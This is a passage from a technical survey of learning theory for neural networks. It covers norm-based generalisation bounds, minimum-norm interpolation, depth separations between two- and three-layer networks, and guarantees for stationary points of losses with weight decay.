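Structure helps greatly at 1,024 inputs, but the bound still needs 10¹⁸ times as much data to halve, so it gives no practical guarantee. It shrinks this slowly because more levels require more layers, and the product of norms grows with each layer. Analyses that count weights instead of limiting norms obtain n^(−1/2) for every row of the table, up to logarithmic factors, but only for networks with fewer weights than samples. Huang and colleagues say they do not know whether either half of their bound is sharp, so the table may reflect the proof technique more than the behaviour of the rule.

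Smooth activation functions can improve the rates in a different setting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, limit the size of each individual weight and let the width grow with the required accuracy. With smooth activations such as GELU, which many language models use, ERM over networks of six or seven layers reaches the minimax rate up to logarithms for targets of any smoothness. They also prove that ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot adapt in this way, because the depth limits how much smoothness they can exploit. Because the width depends on the accuracy, their theorem does not cover networks of arbitrary width, unlike the norm-product bounds.

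### When the right radius is unknown

All these guarantees rely on a good choice of B or K. The right choice depends on the unknown target, as in the transformer bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues. In the theorem of Huang and colleagues, it depends on the target's smoothness and structure.

Structural risk minimisation, a standard technique in learning theory, removes the need to know these properties. It uses a sequence of balls with ‖θ‖² ≤ 1, 2, 4, 8, … and requires the gap bound to hold for all of them at once. Golowich and colleagues recommend such a doubling scale for extending bounds on fixed classes to whichever network training returns. The bound for ball k, with ‖θ‖² ≤ 2^k, is allowed to fail with probability at most δ/((k+1)(k+2)). These probabilities sum to δ over k = 0, 1, 2, …, so the total failure probability is at most δ.

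For two-layer ReLU networks with clipped outputs, each network with ‖θ‖² ≥ 1 lies in a ball whose squared radius is at most 2‖θ‖². With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of every such network is then at most

p(θ) = 8‖θ‖²r/√n + 6√(log(4(k+1)(k+2)/δ)/(2n)),

where k is the number of the smallest ball that contains it. For ‖θ‖² < 1, replace ‖θ‖² with 1 in the formula. The price of not knowing the radius is small. For n = 1,000,000, r = 1 and 95% confidence, a network with squared norm 20 lies in the ball with squared radius 32. Its gap bound is about 0.14, against 0.089 for someone who had fixed the squared radius at 20 in advance.

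The rule is then to return the network θ̂ that minimises L̂(θ) + p(θ) over all weights. For any other network θ′,

R(θ̂) ≤ L̂(θ̂) + p(θ̂) ≤ L̂(θ′) + p(θ′) ≤ R(θ′) + 2p(θ′).

The rule therefore competes with every radius at once, so the theorist never has to specify the best one. This also partly answers the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues that classical theorems concern classes and not single models, since p(θ) depends on the norm of the individual network.

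Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, p(θ) is a multiple of ‖θ‖² for networks with ‖θ‖² ≥ 1. Minimising L̂(θ) + p(θ) is then almost the same as minimising the penalised loss L̂(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² with λ = 16r/√n. This λ depends on the inputs and the sample size but not on the target. For L layers, the same argument gives a penalty on the product of the layers' norms. When the layers are balanced, this penalty grows as ‖θ‖^L, so it differs from weight decay for L > 2.

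## Choosing the smallest weights that fit the data well enough

Min-norm ε-ERM replaces the radius with a tolerance ε on the training loss, so the norm of the returned network is not chosen in advance. The norm is small if a function of low representation cost fits the labels to within ε, and large otherwise.

### Bounding the norm by comparison

Upper bounds for this rule rest on a short argument. Let θ* be any network whose training loss is within ε of the minimum. The rule picks the smallest of all such networks, so its output θ̂ satisfies ‖θ̂‖ ≤ ‖θ*‖. Suppose that θ* depends on the target function but not on the sample. Then the ball of radius ‖θ*‖ is a fixed class, the uniform gap bound τ for that ball covers θ̂, and

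R(θ̂) ≤ L̂(θ̂) + τ ≤ min L̂ + ε + τ.

Only the proof mentions θ*. Someone who applies the rule needs no information about it.

Suppose that noise-free labels come from a ten-unit ReLU network with squared norm 20, and that inputs have length at most 1. That network fits every sample exactly, so it can serve as θ*. With a million samples, clipped outputs and ε = 0.01, the bound of the previous section gives a population risk of at most 0.01 + 0.089, or about 0.1, at 95% confidence. The guarantee for norm-constrained ERM is 0.089 if the user happens to set B² = 20, but 0.33 if the user sets B² = 80 to be safe.

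Often no network reproduces the target exactly, and θ* only approximates it. One must then check that θ* fits the sample. Because θ* does not depend on the sample, L̂(θ*) is an average of n independent losses, each between 0 and 2 when outputs and labels lie in [−1, 1]. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives

L̂(θ*) ≤ R(θ*) + 2√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. A network with population risk ε/2 therefore qualifies as θ* once n ≥ 8 log(1/δ)/ε².

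### Choosing the tolerance

Lowering ε reduces the first term of the bound but can raise the second, because a closer fit may need larger weights. Let b(ε) be the smallest norm with which a network can come within ε of the target. For two-layer ReLU networks on inputs of length at most 1, the sum to minimise is roughly ε + 4b(ε)²/√n. If b(ε) stays bounded as ε falls, there is little to gain from taking ε much below 1/√n. If b(ε)² grows like 1/ε, the two terms balance at ε = 2n^(−1/4), which is about 0.06 for a million samples.

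So the ideal ε depends on the target, as the ideal radius does. But ε is in units of loss, and for noise-free targets with bounded b(ε), a tolerance of order 1/√n works without knowing more about the target.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A priori generalization error for two-layer ReLU neural network*, apply this argument to a variant that minimises the distance ‖θ − θ₀‖ from the initial weights θ₀. They measure a target f by γ(f), the integral of its Fourier transform's magnitude weighted by the squared frequency. To construct θ*, they write f as an average over infinitely many ReLU units and sample m of them at random. The sampled network has training loss at most 8γ(f)²/m, and its norm has a bound that does not depend on m. Any width above 8γ(f)²/ε, plus three units for the linear part of f, is therefore enough to bring the training loss below ε. For γ(f) = 1 and ε = 0.01, about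 800 units are enough, whatever the number of samples n. The resulting error is at most C/√n + ε, where C depends on the target and the initial weights.

The guarantee for ε = 0 needs far wider networks. *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2019) studies two-layer networks that fit noise-free labels exactly with the smallest possible sum of |a|‖w‖₁ over the units, where ‖w‖₁ adds up the absolute inner weights and bias. Up to logarithmic factors, it bounds the population risk by a multiple of (‖f*‖² + 1)/√n, where ‖f*‖ is the corresponding norm of the target f*. A sampled network leaves a small error at each training point, so the comparison network needs extra units that cancel all n errors without adding much norm. The theorem therefore assumes a width of at least 8n² ln(2n²)/λₙ², where λₙ is the smallest eigenvalue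 of a matrix measuring how similarly random ReLU units respond to each pair of training inputs. With the paper's scaling, λₙ is at most 1, so for 1,000 samples the theorem assumes more than 100 million units.

E and colleagues point to experiments in which minimum-norm interpolants generalise very badly when the model is not wide enough, and note that explicitly regularised models have guarantees that do not require this width. A positive ε also matters if the labels are noisy, because the true function then has a positive training loss and ε = 0 excludes it from the comparison.

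### Which functions need only small weights

The comparison argument is useful only for targets that some network of small norm can approximate. For functions of one real variable, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, determine the two-layer representation cost exactly, assuming that the biases carry no penalty:

C₂(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

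The first term is the total variation of the slope, which is the total amount the slope changes, counting rises and falls alike. To see why it appears, we can rescale each unit so that its inner weight is +1 or −1. The unit is then a[x − b]₊ or a[b − x]₊, and the quantity being minimised is Σ|a|. Each unit changes the slope of f by a at the point b, so the total variation cannot exceed Σ|a|.

The second term comes from the slopes of f far from the data. A unit that is active to the right of b adds a to f′(∞), and one that is active to the left subtracts a from f′(−∞), so the absolute value of the sum of the two slopes is also at most Σ|a|. The larger of the two bounds is attainable because [x − b]₊ and [b − x]₊ have the same kink and differ only by a linear function, so we can often adjust the linear part of f without changing Σ|a| by switching the side on which units are active.

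This formula gives 2 for both |x| and x. For a hat function, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a distance h and falls back to 0 over the same distance, it gives 4/h, because the slope changes by 1/h, then 2/h, then 1/h.

For interpolation in one dimension, Savarese and colleagues show that joining neighbouring data points with straight lines always gives a minimum-cost function, though generally not the only one. Where the data bend in one direction, the slope can change gradually or abruptly with the same total variation. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, with a small weight penalty, and both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed different functions. A theorem about min-norm ε-ERM must therefore either cover every network of smallest norm or state how the rule breaks ties.

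In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019), Ongie, Soudry and colleagues extend the formula to inputs with d coordinates. Their version uses the Radon transform, which assigns to each hyperplane w·x = b the integral of f over that hyperplane. A ReLU unit is linear everywhere except on its own hyperplane. The sum of the second derivatives of f at a point x therefore collects the outer weights of all units whose hyperplanes pass through x. Inverting this relation recovers the outer weights from f, and adding up their absolute values gives the cost. For odd d and sufficiently smooth f, the result is

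C₂(f) = (1/(2(2π)^(d−1))) ∫∫ |∂_b^(d+1) Rad f(w, b)| dw db,

where Rad f here stands for the Radon transform and the network may also include one linear term without a penalty. For d = 1 the formula reduces to ∫|f″|.

The derivative has order d + 1, so functions must be smoother in higher dimensions to have a low representational cost. The radial bump (1 − ‖x‖²)ᵏ, set to zero outside the unit ball, has finite cost in odd dimension d ≥ 3 only if k ≥ (d + 1)/2. In three dimensions with k = 2, its cost is about 46. Shrinking it to radius s multiplies the cost by 1/s, so a bump of radius 0.1 has a cost of about 460. Ongie and colleagues consider this increase desirable, because otherwise the minimum-norm fit to any dataset would consist of narrow spikes at the data points.

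They also show that no kernel method has this cost as its norm. A kernel norm obeys the parallelogram law, so two functions of norm 1 cannot have a sum and a difference that both have norm 2. Under this cost, two ReLU units of norm 1 that face in different, non-opposite directions do have such a sum and difference.

The weight norm needed to represent a function can depend strongly on depth. A finite three-layer network computes the pyramid function [1 − (|x₁| + … + |x_d|)]₊ exactly, but for d ≥ 2 no two-layer network, however wide, can represent it with finite weight norm. This result concerns exact representation over the whole space. A learner only needs to approximate the function where the data lie, which could require a much smaller norm.

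### A lower bound from cheap interpolants

The same comparison can prove that the rule fails. Suppose that every network with population risk at most r₀ has norm at least A. Suppose also that, for a typical sample of size n, some network with norm at most B(n) fits all the labels and so has zero training loss. This network satisfies the constraint for every ε, so the rule must return a network of norm at most B(n). If B(n) < A, the returned network has population risk above r₀. Reaching risk r₀ therefore requires enough samples that B(n) is at least A, whatever the value of ε.

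Linear regression is the simplest case. Suppose the input has d independent standard normal coordinates, the predictor is w·x, and the labels are w*·x with ‖w*‖ = 1. The population risk is ½‖w − w*‖². A risk of at most 1/8 requires ‖w − w*‖ ≤ ½, so ‖w‖ ≥ ½ and A = ½. With n < d samples, the minimum-norm interpolant is the projection of w* onto the span of the inputs, and its norm is about √(n/d). For d = 1,000 and n = 200, the norm is about 0.45, so its risk must exceed 0.125. The actual risk is about 0.4, so the bound is valid but quite loose here.

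For neural networks, the main task is to prove that A is large and B(n) is small. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use this strategy for recurrent networks, and Parkinson and colleagues use it to compare networks of depth two and three.

### Two layers against three on one target

In the construction of Parkinson and colleagues, each input is a pair of independent, uniformly random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions, and so has 2d coordinates. The label is

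f_d(u, v) = ψ(√d · u·v),

without noise. The function ψ is a triangular wave with 3d full cycles between −1 and 1, and it is zero outside that interval. The label thus depends on the inner product of u and v alone, but it oscillates quickly as the inner product changes.

For depth three, they analyse min-norm ε-ERM with a fixed threshold t on the training loss, a rule that needs only the sample. Nobody knows whether a lowest-cost network always exists at depth three, so they also allow an approximate version. For a fixed factor α ≥ 1, it may return any network with training loss at most αt and cost at most α times the lowest possible.

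The depth-two analysis uses an oracle that no real learner could implement. The oracle picks the point with the lowest population risk on the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions for which neither training loss nor norm can fall without the other rising. A lower bound for the oracle therefore holds for every threshold t and every global minimiser of L̂(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², for all λ > 0.

**The cost of a good two-layer predictor.** A polynomial of degree below 2d in the inner product changes sign at most 2d − 1 times, so it keeps one sign on at least d + 1 of the wave's 3d cycles, while the wave takes both. This means no such polynomial approximates the target well. The part of the target that these polynomials miss is also hard to approximate with ReLU units. To show this, Parkinson and colleagues adapt a 2017 argument by Daniely that uses spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines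 on a sphere. Roughly, a single unit responds to one direction and can match only a fraction 1/√N of the missing part, where N is the number of independent spherical harmonics of degree 2d. The total cost must then be of order √N, and N exceeds 2^d for large d. They conclude that a two-layer network with population risk below about 0.00014 has a cost of at least 2^(Cd) for some constant C > 0.

Parkinson and colleagues build an interpolating network with one hat function per sample. The hat for sample xⱼ varies only along the direction of xⱼ, peaks at xⱼ and is zero outside a thin slab around it. If all samples are at least η apart, a hat of half-width h = η²/(2√2) is zero at every other sample. The penalty on each hat's weights and biases is at most 8/h, which is larger than the 4/h in the one-dimensional formula because that formula doesn't penalise biases.

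The probability that some pair among n samples lies closer than η is less than n²η^(d−1). Setting this to ½ gives an η of about n^(−2/(d−1)). Adding up the n hats, they find that with probability at least ½, some interpolant has

C₂ ≤ 32√2 · n^((d+3)/(d−1)).

The bound holds for d ≥ 3. At d = 21 it grows like n^1.2, and for large d it is nearly proportional to n, because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart and the slabs can be wide.

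The oracle cannot return a network with a larger norm than the interpolant. Such a network would not be on the Pareto frontier, because the interpolant has a smaller norm and no greater training loss. The table combines the two bounds, using the constants from the proof.

| d | Input coordinates | Cost that risk below 0.00014 requires | Samples up to which the oracle's risk exceeds 0.00014 with probability ½ or more |
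|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 42 | 1.2 × 10⁵ | about 700 |
| 42 | 84 | 5 × 10¹³ | about 10¹¹ |
| 63 | 126 | 2 × 10²² | about 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The theorem shows that the oracle's expected risk is at least 0.00005 whenever d is large enough and n < 2^(C₁d), for a constant C₁ > 0. This bound is far below the risk of a network that always predicts zero, which is about 0.11 on this problem. The theorem therefore rules out arbitrarily accurate learning but does not show that the oracle does as badly as that network. Parkinson and colleagues expect that a sharper analysis would give a larger lower bound.

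**Learning the target with three layers.** A deeper network can compute the inner product first and the wave afterwards. For unit vectors,

u·v = Σᵢ ((uᵢ + vᵢ)/√2)² − 1,

so the first hidden layer needs to approximate only d squares of single numbers, with K pairs of ReLU units for each. The second hidden layer computes the triangular wave exactly with 6d + 2 units. The error of the whole network is of order d^(5/2)/K. Its representation cost is of order d^(5/2) for every K, so a closer fit takes more units but no more norm. This network serves as θ*, and the rule's output has a cost of order d^(5/2) at most.

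For three-layer networks of cost at most M, Parkinson and colleagues bound the generalisation gap by a multiple of M³√(log(1/δ)/n). Inserting M = d^(5/2) and requiring a population risk of at most ε, they take the threshold t = ε/4 and obtain a sample complexity of

O(d¹⁵ log(1/δ)/ε²).

Under the approximate rule, the bound grows as α⁶.

The contrast is therefore between exponential and polynomial growth in d. The proven bounds do not show a difference between the depths at moderate d. At d = 63, d¹⁵ is about 10²⁷, more than the 3 × 10¹⁹ samples in the table. One factor of M^(3/2) in the gap bound arises because a large-norm network can have large outputs and therefore large losses. Clipping the outputs to [−1, 1] removes this factor and reduces d¹⁵ to d^7.5.

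The results hold at finite width. The lower bound applies to two-layer networks with more than 3n units, and the upper bound to three-layer networks whose width is at least of order d^(7/2)/√ε.

### Why two layers never win by more than a polynomial factor

Parkinson and colleagues show that three layers need at most polynomially more samples than two to learn a noise-free target with values in [−1, 1] on the same input distribution.

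They start from the assumption that the two-layer oracle reaches risk ε with m₂(ε) samples. For some sample of about that size, the oracle's output must be accurate and an interpolant must be cheap. The output is on the Pareto frontier, so it costs no more than the interpolant. An accurate two-layer network with a cost of order m₂^((d+3)/(d−1)) therefore exists. The identity z = [z]₊ − [−z]₊ lets one insert an extra layer that passes the input on unchanged, which gives

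C₃(f) ≤ (4/3)(d + C₂(f)).

The comparison argument then applies to the three-layer rule with this network as θ*. The rule reaches risk ε with

O(ε⁻² (d + m₂(ε/64)^((d+3)/(d−1)))⁶ log(1/δ))

samples, which is polynomial in d whenever m₂ is. The sixth power makes the guarantee very weak in practice. If two layers need 1,000 samples at d = 21, the expression in brackets is about 4,000, and its sixth power is about 4 × 10²¹.

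The proof also shows that, for this input distribution, the comparison argument is tight at depth two up to polynomial factors. If a family of targets has accurate two-layer approximations with polynomial weight norm, min-norm ε-ERM learns it from polynomially many samples. Conversely, if min-norm ε-ERM, or even the oracle, can learn the family from polynomially many samples, such approximations must exist.

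### Limits of the separation and newer results

Parkinson and colleagues name two limits of their work besides its neglect of optimisation. Their bounds may be loose, and the target becomes steeper as d grows. The slope of f_d as a function of the inner product is 6d√d, about 580 at d = 21, so a tiny change in the input can reverse the sign of the label, which is uncommon in practical prediction problems.

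A sampling lemma in the same paper connects newer work on width to the steepness problem. It shows that any two-layer network of cost C is within a root-mean-square distance e of one with about 3C²/e² units. A target that requires exponentially many units therefore also requires exponential cost, so a separation in width can give one in norm. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) reviews a recent result by Safran and co-authors that separates depth two from depth three on the unit ball with a target of constant steepness. The result assumes that the two-layer network's weights are at most exponentially large, which is true of the network from the sampling lemma when C is not too large. A separation in sample complexity would still require showing that the three-layer network has polynomial norm and that low-cost interpolants exist under that data distribution.

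The input distribution matters here. Safran also recalls a theorem by Hsu and colleagues that, for inputs spread uniformly over the cube [−1, 1]^d, two-layer networks of polynomial width approximate every target whose steepness is bounded by a constant to any fixed accuracy.

The main theorem in *Every Layer Counts* separates depths k and k + 1 for every k ≥ 2. A network of depth k + 1 and width of order d⁴ computes the target exactly, while any network of depth k and width at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has a risk of at least 1/48, however large its weights. However, all the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin, and the gap bound for norm-limited networks grows in proportion to the length of the inputs. The comparison argument therefore gives an exponential sample complexity for the deeper network too. The theorem settles a decade-old question about width, but it does not extend the norm-based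 separation to deeper networks.

Other recent results do account for optimisation. According to *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), earlier depth separations that consider training compare only two-layer and three-layer networks. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study deeper networks, using targets on d inputs that are each +1 or −1. The simplest target is a weighted sum of products of two neighbouring inputs, products of four, of eight, and so on up to the product of all d. A network with log₂ d + 1 layers can build each level from the one below. They prove that training such a network layer by layer with coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, learns the target in polynomial time from polynomially many samples.

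For large d, networks of constant depth and polynomial width have a risk of at least 1/32 on the same target if their activations are smooth and their weight matrices have small spectral norms. For one hidden layer, the spectral norm must be below d^(1/512). A network that violates this condition may still have a modest norm, so the result gives only a tiny value of A for the low-norm interpolant argument. The training procedure also differs from gradient descent with weight decay. Ren and colleagues therefore show that training can exploit depth, but not that it does so by finding the smallest weights that fit the data.

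## Stationary points of a loss with a weight penalty

Norm-constrained ERM and min-norm ε-ERM both assume that training solves a global optimisation problem. Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, point out that with a non-convex loss one usually cannot even verify that a given point is a global minimiser. Many gradient methods, however, provably find points where the gradient is close to zero. A theorem about regularised stationary points therefore covers the point that gradient descent with weight decay would ideally converge to, even if another point has a lower regularised loss.

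Some stationary points, such as the origin, are bad solutions, so a proof that a stationary point predicts well has to bound the generalisation gap and also show that the training loss is low. Stationarity bounds the gap through the norm of the weights, but proving that the training loss is low requires further assumptions.

### The norm of a stationary point

Let the network be positively homogeneous of degree k, so that f(cθ; x) = cᵏf(θ; x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives Euler's identity:

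θ·∇f(θ; x) = k f(θ; x).

Now take the inner product of the stationarity equation ∇L̂(θ) + λθ = 0 with θ. The loss on one sample has gradient (f − y)∇f, so, writing avg for the average over the n training samples,

λ‖θ‖² = avg((y − f) θ·∇f) = k·avg((y − f)f).

For a given label y, the product (y − f)f is largest at f = y/2, where it equals y²/4. Every regularised stationary point therefore satisfies

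‖θ‖² ≤ k·avg(y²)/(4λ).

The derivation does not assume that θ is a minimum of any kind, and the bound does not depend on the network's width or the inputs. The derivation also holds at the kink of the ReLU, because at z = 0 both [z]₊ and z times any assigned slope are zero.

The network f(x) = a·w·x with one sample x = y = 1 has k = 2. At λ = 0.1, its non-zero stationary points have squared norm 1.8 and prediction 0.9. The left side of the identity is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, and the right side is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The bound on the squared norm is 5, which is loose here but can be tight for other values of λ.

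| λ | Prediction at the non-zero stationary points | Squared norm | Bound on the squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 50 |

The bound is exact when the penalty halves the prediction. It becomes loose for small λ because y − f is small when the network fits well, and the step to y²/4 does not use this.

For a global minimiser, comparing the penalised loss with its value at zero weights also gives ‖θ‖² ≤ avg(y²)/λ. With two or three layers, the bound from stationarity is smaller, even though it applies to many more points.

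The same argument applies to each layer separately. The output is homogeneous of degree 1 in each weight matrix Wⱼ, so λ‖Wⱼ‖_F² = avg((y − f)f) for every layer j. All layers of a stationary network therefore have the same Frobenius norm, and the product M of these norms, which controls the complexity of deep networks, is at most (avg(y²)/(4λ))^(L/2) for L layers. With labels ±1 and λ = 0.1, this bound is 2.5 for two layers and about 98 for ten. With λ = 0.01, it rises to 25 and almost ten million.

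Training never stops exactly at a stationary point. If the penalised loss has a gradient of length at most ε at θ, the inner product adds at most ε‖θ‖ to the identity, and solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives

‖θ‖ ≤ ε/λ + √(k·avg(y²)/(4λ)).

In the example with λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound on ‖θ‖ rises only from 2.24 to 2.34.

Homogeneity is a stronger restriction. Biases in a deep network break it, as do many modern components. Wang and colleagues measure the violation by the Euler residual, the difference between kf and θ·∇f. If the residual is at most e on every sample, the identity holds up to an error of e·avg|y − f|, so the norm bound weakens gradually as e grows. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) reports that in pre-trained language models, departures from homogeneity and stationarity only mildly affect the measured ranks and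 norms of the weight matrices.

A network with normalisation layers, which rescale the previous layer's outputs to a standard size, has no regularised stationary point for gradient descent to reach. Scaling the weights W that feed such a layer leaves the function unchanged, so W·∇f = 0 and the identity becomes λ‖W‖² = 0. No non-zero W satisfies this, because shrinking W always lowers the penalty without affecting the fit.

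### A small gap with a poor fit

Consider a two-layer ReLU network with inputs of length at most r and labels in [−1, 1]. Every stationary point has ‖θ‖² ≤ 1/(2λ), a radius that does not depend on the sample. The uniform bound for the norm ball then covers all stationary points at once. After clipping the outputs to [−1, 1], the generalisation gap is at most

2r/(λ√n) + 6√(log(4/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million samples, r = 1 and 95% confidence, this is about 0.029 at λ = 0.1 and 0.21 at λ = 0.01. If λ falls as fast as 1/√n, the bound no longer shrinks with more data. One can then compute the norm of the network that training returned and use the penalty p(θ) from structural risk minimisation, which depends on the actual norm.

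The identity also determines the training loss. Expanding the square in L̂ and substituting for avg((y − f)f) gives

L̂(θ) = L̂(0) − ½avg(f²) − (λ/k)‖θ‖².

In the example this is 0.5 − 0.405 − 0.09 = 0.005, as expected. Homogeneity and stationarity therefore guarantee only that every stationary point other than the origin fits the sample better than a network that always outputs zero, and the improvement may be slight. The origin has a tiny generalisation gap because its training loss, ½avg(y²), is close to its population risk, ½E[y²], but both are high.

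### Certifying a global minimum

One way to rule out a poor fit is to test whether the stationary point is a global minimiser of the penalised loss. For a two-layer ReLU network, let e = y − f be the error on each training sample and define

P = (1/λ) · sup |avg(e·[u·x]₊)|, over ‖u‖ = 1.

P measures how strongly a single unit could correlate with the remaining errors. Applying the homogeneity identity to one non-zero unit shows that its direction u satisfies |avg(e·[u·x]₊)| = λ. P is therefore at least 1 at every stationary point except the origin. If P > 1, adding a new unit in the best direction with weights of small size s lowers the penalised loss by about λ(P − 1)s². If P = 1, the network is optimal among two-layer networks of any width.

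To prove this, let g be any function that a two-layer network can express, with representation cost C₂(g). The squared loss is convex in the predictions, so

L̂(g) ≥ L̂(f) − avg(eg) + avg(ef).

At a stationary point avg(ef) = (λ/2)‖θ‖², by the identity with k = 2. Since g is a sum of unit-length ReLU units whose coefficients have absolute values adding up to C₂(g), avg(eg) is at most λP·C₂(g). Rearranging gives

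L̂(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² ≤ [L̂(g) + λC₂(g)] + λC₂(g)(P − 1).

The square bracket is the lowest penalised loss of any two-layer network that expresses g. The last term is zero when P = 1, so no g can then achieve a lower penalised loss. In the linear example, P is |1 − aw|/λ, which is 1 at a = w = ±√0.9 and 10 at the origin.

This inequality also yields a bound on the population risk. Take g to be the target and set λ = 16r/√n, so that p(θ) is (λ/2)‖θ‖² plus a small confidence term whenever ‖θ‖² ≥ 1. Suppose the labels are noise-free and come from the ten-unit network with squared norm 20, so C₂(g) is at most 10. For a million samples and r = 1, a stationary point with P = 1 has population risk at most about 0.18 at 95% confidence. With P = 3 the bound is about 0.5, and a network that always outputs zero also achieves this.

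The certificate goes back to Haeffele and Vidal's work on optimisation. *A Convex Relaxation Approach to Generalization Analysis for Parallel Positively Homogeneous Networks* (Tadipatri, Agterberg and colleagues, 2025) extends it to generalisation. The extension covers any network that is a sum of R sub-networks, with a penalty of the same degree of homogeneity as the sub-networks. The smallest penalty needed to express a function f is then convex in f. Minimising over functions is a convex problem whose minimum is never above that of the original problem, and the counterpart of P, called the polar, controls the difference at a stationary point.

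The main theorem of Tadipatri and colleagues assumes a smooth convex loss, inputs with light tails, and labels that depend smoothly on the input and on Gaussian noise. The stationary points must have bounded weights and at most R sub-networks. The network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change with the input, must stay below a bound that does not grow with R, an assumption they support with simulations. With high probability, the generalisation gap at every such stationary point is at most an optimisation error, proportional to P − 1, plus a statistical error of order √(R·D/n) up to logarithms, where D is the number of weights in one sub-network.

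The sample size must therefore exceed the number of weights. A two-layer ReLU network with 100 inputs, one output and 1,000 units needs on the order of 100,000 samples. The sample size required for a single attention layer, the transformer component that combines information across a sequence, does not depend on the sequence's length. An earlier convex analysis by Bach needed a sample size that grows quadratically with width. Norm-based bounds hold for any width, so they are stronger for very wide networks with small weights.

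Computing P exactly is difficult for ReLU networks because it requires searching over all directions u. In their corollary for two-layer ReLU networks, Tadipatri and colleagues replace λP with avg(|e|·‖x‖), which is easy to compute but can be much larger. Errors caused by noise vary in sign, so they largely cancel in avg(e·[u·x]₊) but not in avg(|e|·‖x‖). For example, the errors of a network equal to the true function are pure noise. If the inputs have length 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, this network has avg(|e|·‖x‖) ≈ 0.08, which is five times λ when λ = 0.016.

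### Curvature towards the target

In regression with a single weight vector β, statisticians can prove that every stationary point is good without computing a certificate. Let β* be the true vector and suppose that the training loss has curvature at least α in every direction, meaning that

(∇L̂(β) − ∇L̂(β*))·(β − β*) ≥ α‖β − β*‖².

Substituting ∇L̂(β) = −λβ at a stationary point gives

‖β − β*‖ ≤ (λ‖β*‖ + ‖∇L̂(β*)‖)/(α + λ).

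The gradient at the true parameter β* is an average of n independent mean-zero terms, so it is small when n is large. All stationary points then lie close to β*.

With more weights than samples, a loss cannot have curvature in every direction. *Regularized M-estimators with Nonconvexity* (Loh and Wainwright, 2013) therefore requires curvature only along differences β − β* whose absolute entries have a small sum relative to their Euclidean length. The penalty is either on the absolute values of the weights or a nonconvex one that levels off for large weights. If β* has s non-zero entries out of p, every stationary point lies within squared distance of order s·log p/n of β*. For p = n = 10,000 and s = 10, this is about 0.009, ignoring constants. In the paper's simulations, gradient descent from different starting points reached different local minima, but all had nearly the same statistical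 error.

Neural networks violate the curvature condition even in the smallest example, a·w·x. With λ = 0.1, the stationary points a = w = √0.9 and a = w = −√0.9 express the same function, and the origin lies halfway between them. Taheri, Xie and Lederer (2022), in *Statistical Guarantees for Approximate Stationary Points of Simple Neural Networks*, call such curvature assumptions infeasible for neural networks. They instead study networks γ·Θx, with one hidden layer and no ReLUs, and penalise the absolute values of the weights. They show that suitably rescaling the two layers against each other makes the curvature of the population risk non-negative in a given direction.

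Assuming Gaussian inputs, Gaussian noise and a target of the same form, they conclude that stationary points with moderate weights have excess risk of order (log n)²√(log(np)/n), where n is the number of samples and p the number of weights. If a point's penalised training loss is within τ of a stationary point's, its excess risk is larger by τ, up to constants. With 100 inputs, ten hidden units and a million samples, the logarithms raise the expression to about 0.87, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

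Their theorem is stated for every stationary point with moderate weights, including saddle points, but the origin is a counterexample. It satisfies their definition of a stationary point, yet with the loss ½(f − y)² its excess risk is half the variance of the target function, however large n is. The curvature step assumes that ΘΘᵀ is invertible, which is false at the origin. The theorem therefore needs a further condition that excludes such points.

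Taheri and colleagues also trained networks with ten inputs and ten hidden units repeatedly on the same 500 samples and compared the runs with the lowest and highest training errors. For linear networks, the worse run had 15% higher training error and 0.01% higher test error. For ReLU networks, the increases were 11% and 9%. In this small experiment, imperfect optimisation had little effect on test error, although the random starts presumably kept the runs away from the origin.

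### When the gradients converge

A different argument compares gradients instead of losses. Suppose that ∇L̂ and ∇R differ by at most ε everywhere in a ball that contains the stationary point θ̂. Since ∇L̂(θ̂) = −λθ̂,

‖∇R(θ̂)‖ ≤ λ‖θ̂‖ + ε.

θ̂ is then nearly stationary for the population risk R as well. If all nearly stationary points of R have low risk, θ̂ predicts well.

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) prove in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* that, for smooth losses with p weights, ε is of order √(p log n/n) and the second derivatives converge at the same rate. If the population risk has only isolated stationary points, with curvature bounded away from zero in every direction, the training loss has a matching stationary point of the same type (minimum or saddle) near each of them.

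For a single sigmoid unit that predicts a 0/1 label from d inputs, the population risk has just one stationary point. With a sample size of order d log d, the training loss therefore has a unique local minimum in the ball, and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast.

Larger networks do not meet these conditions. The theorem requires more samples than weights, and the stationary points of a ReLU network need not be isolated. Splitting a unit (a, w) into (√t·a, √t·w) and (√(1−t)·a, √(1−t)·w), for any t between 0 and 1, changes neither the function nor the norm. If a network has a spare unit with zero weights, splitting another unit this way turns a single stationary point into a continuous family.

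Foster and colleagues remove the dependence on the number of weights by limiting norms instead, and obtain a full theorem for regularised stationary points of a single smooth unit. The prediction is σ(w·x) for an increasing function σ with slope between c and C, and the mean of the label given x is σ(w*·x). Then

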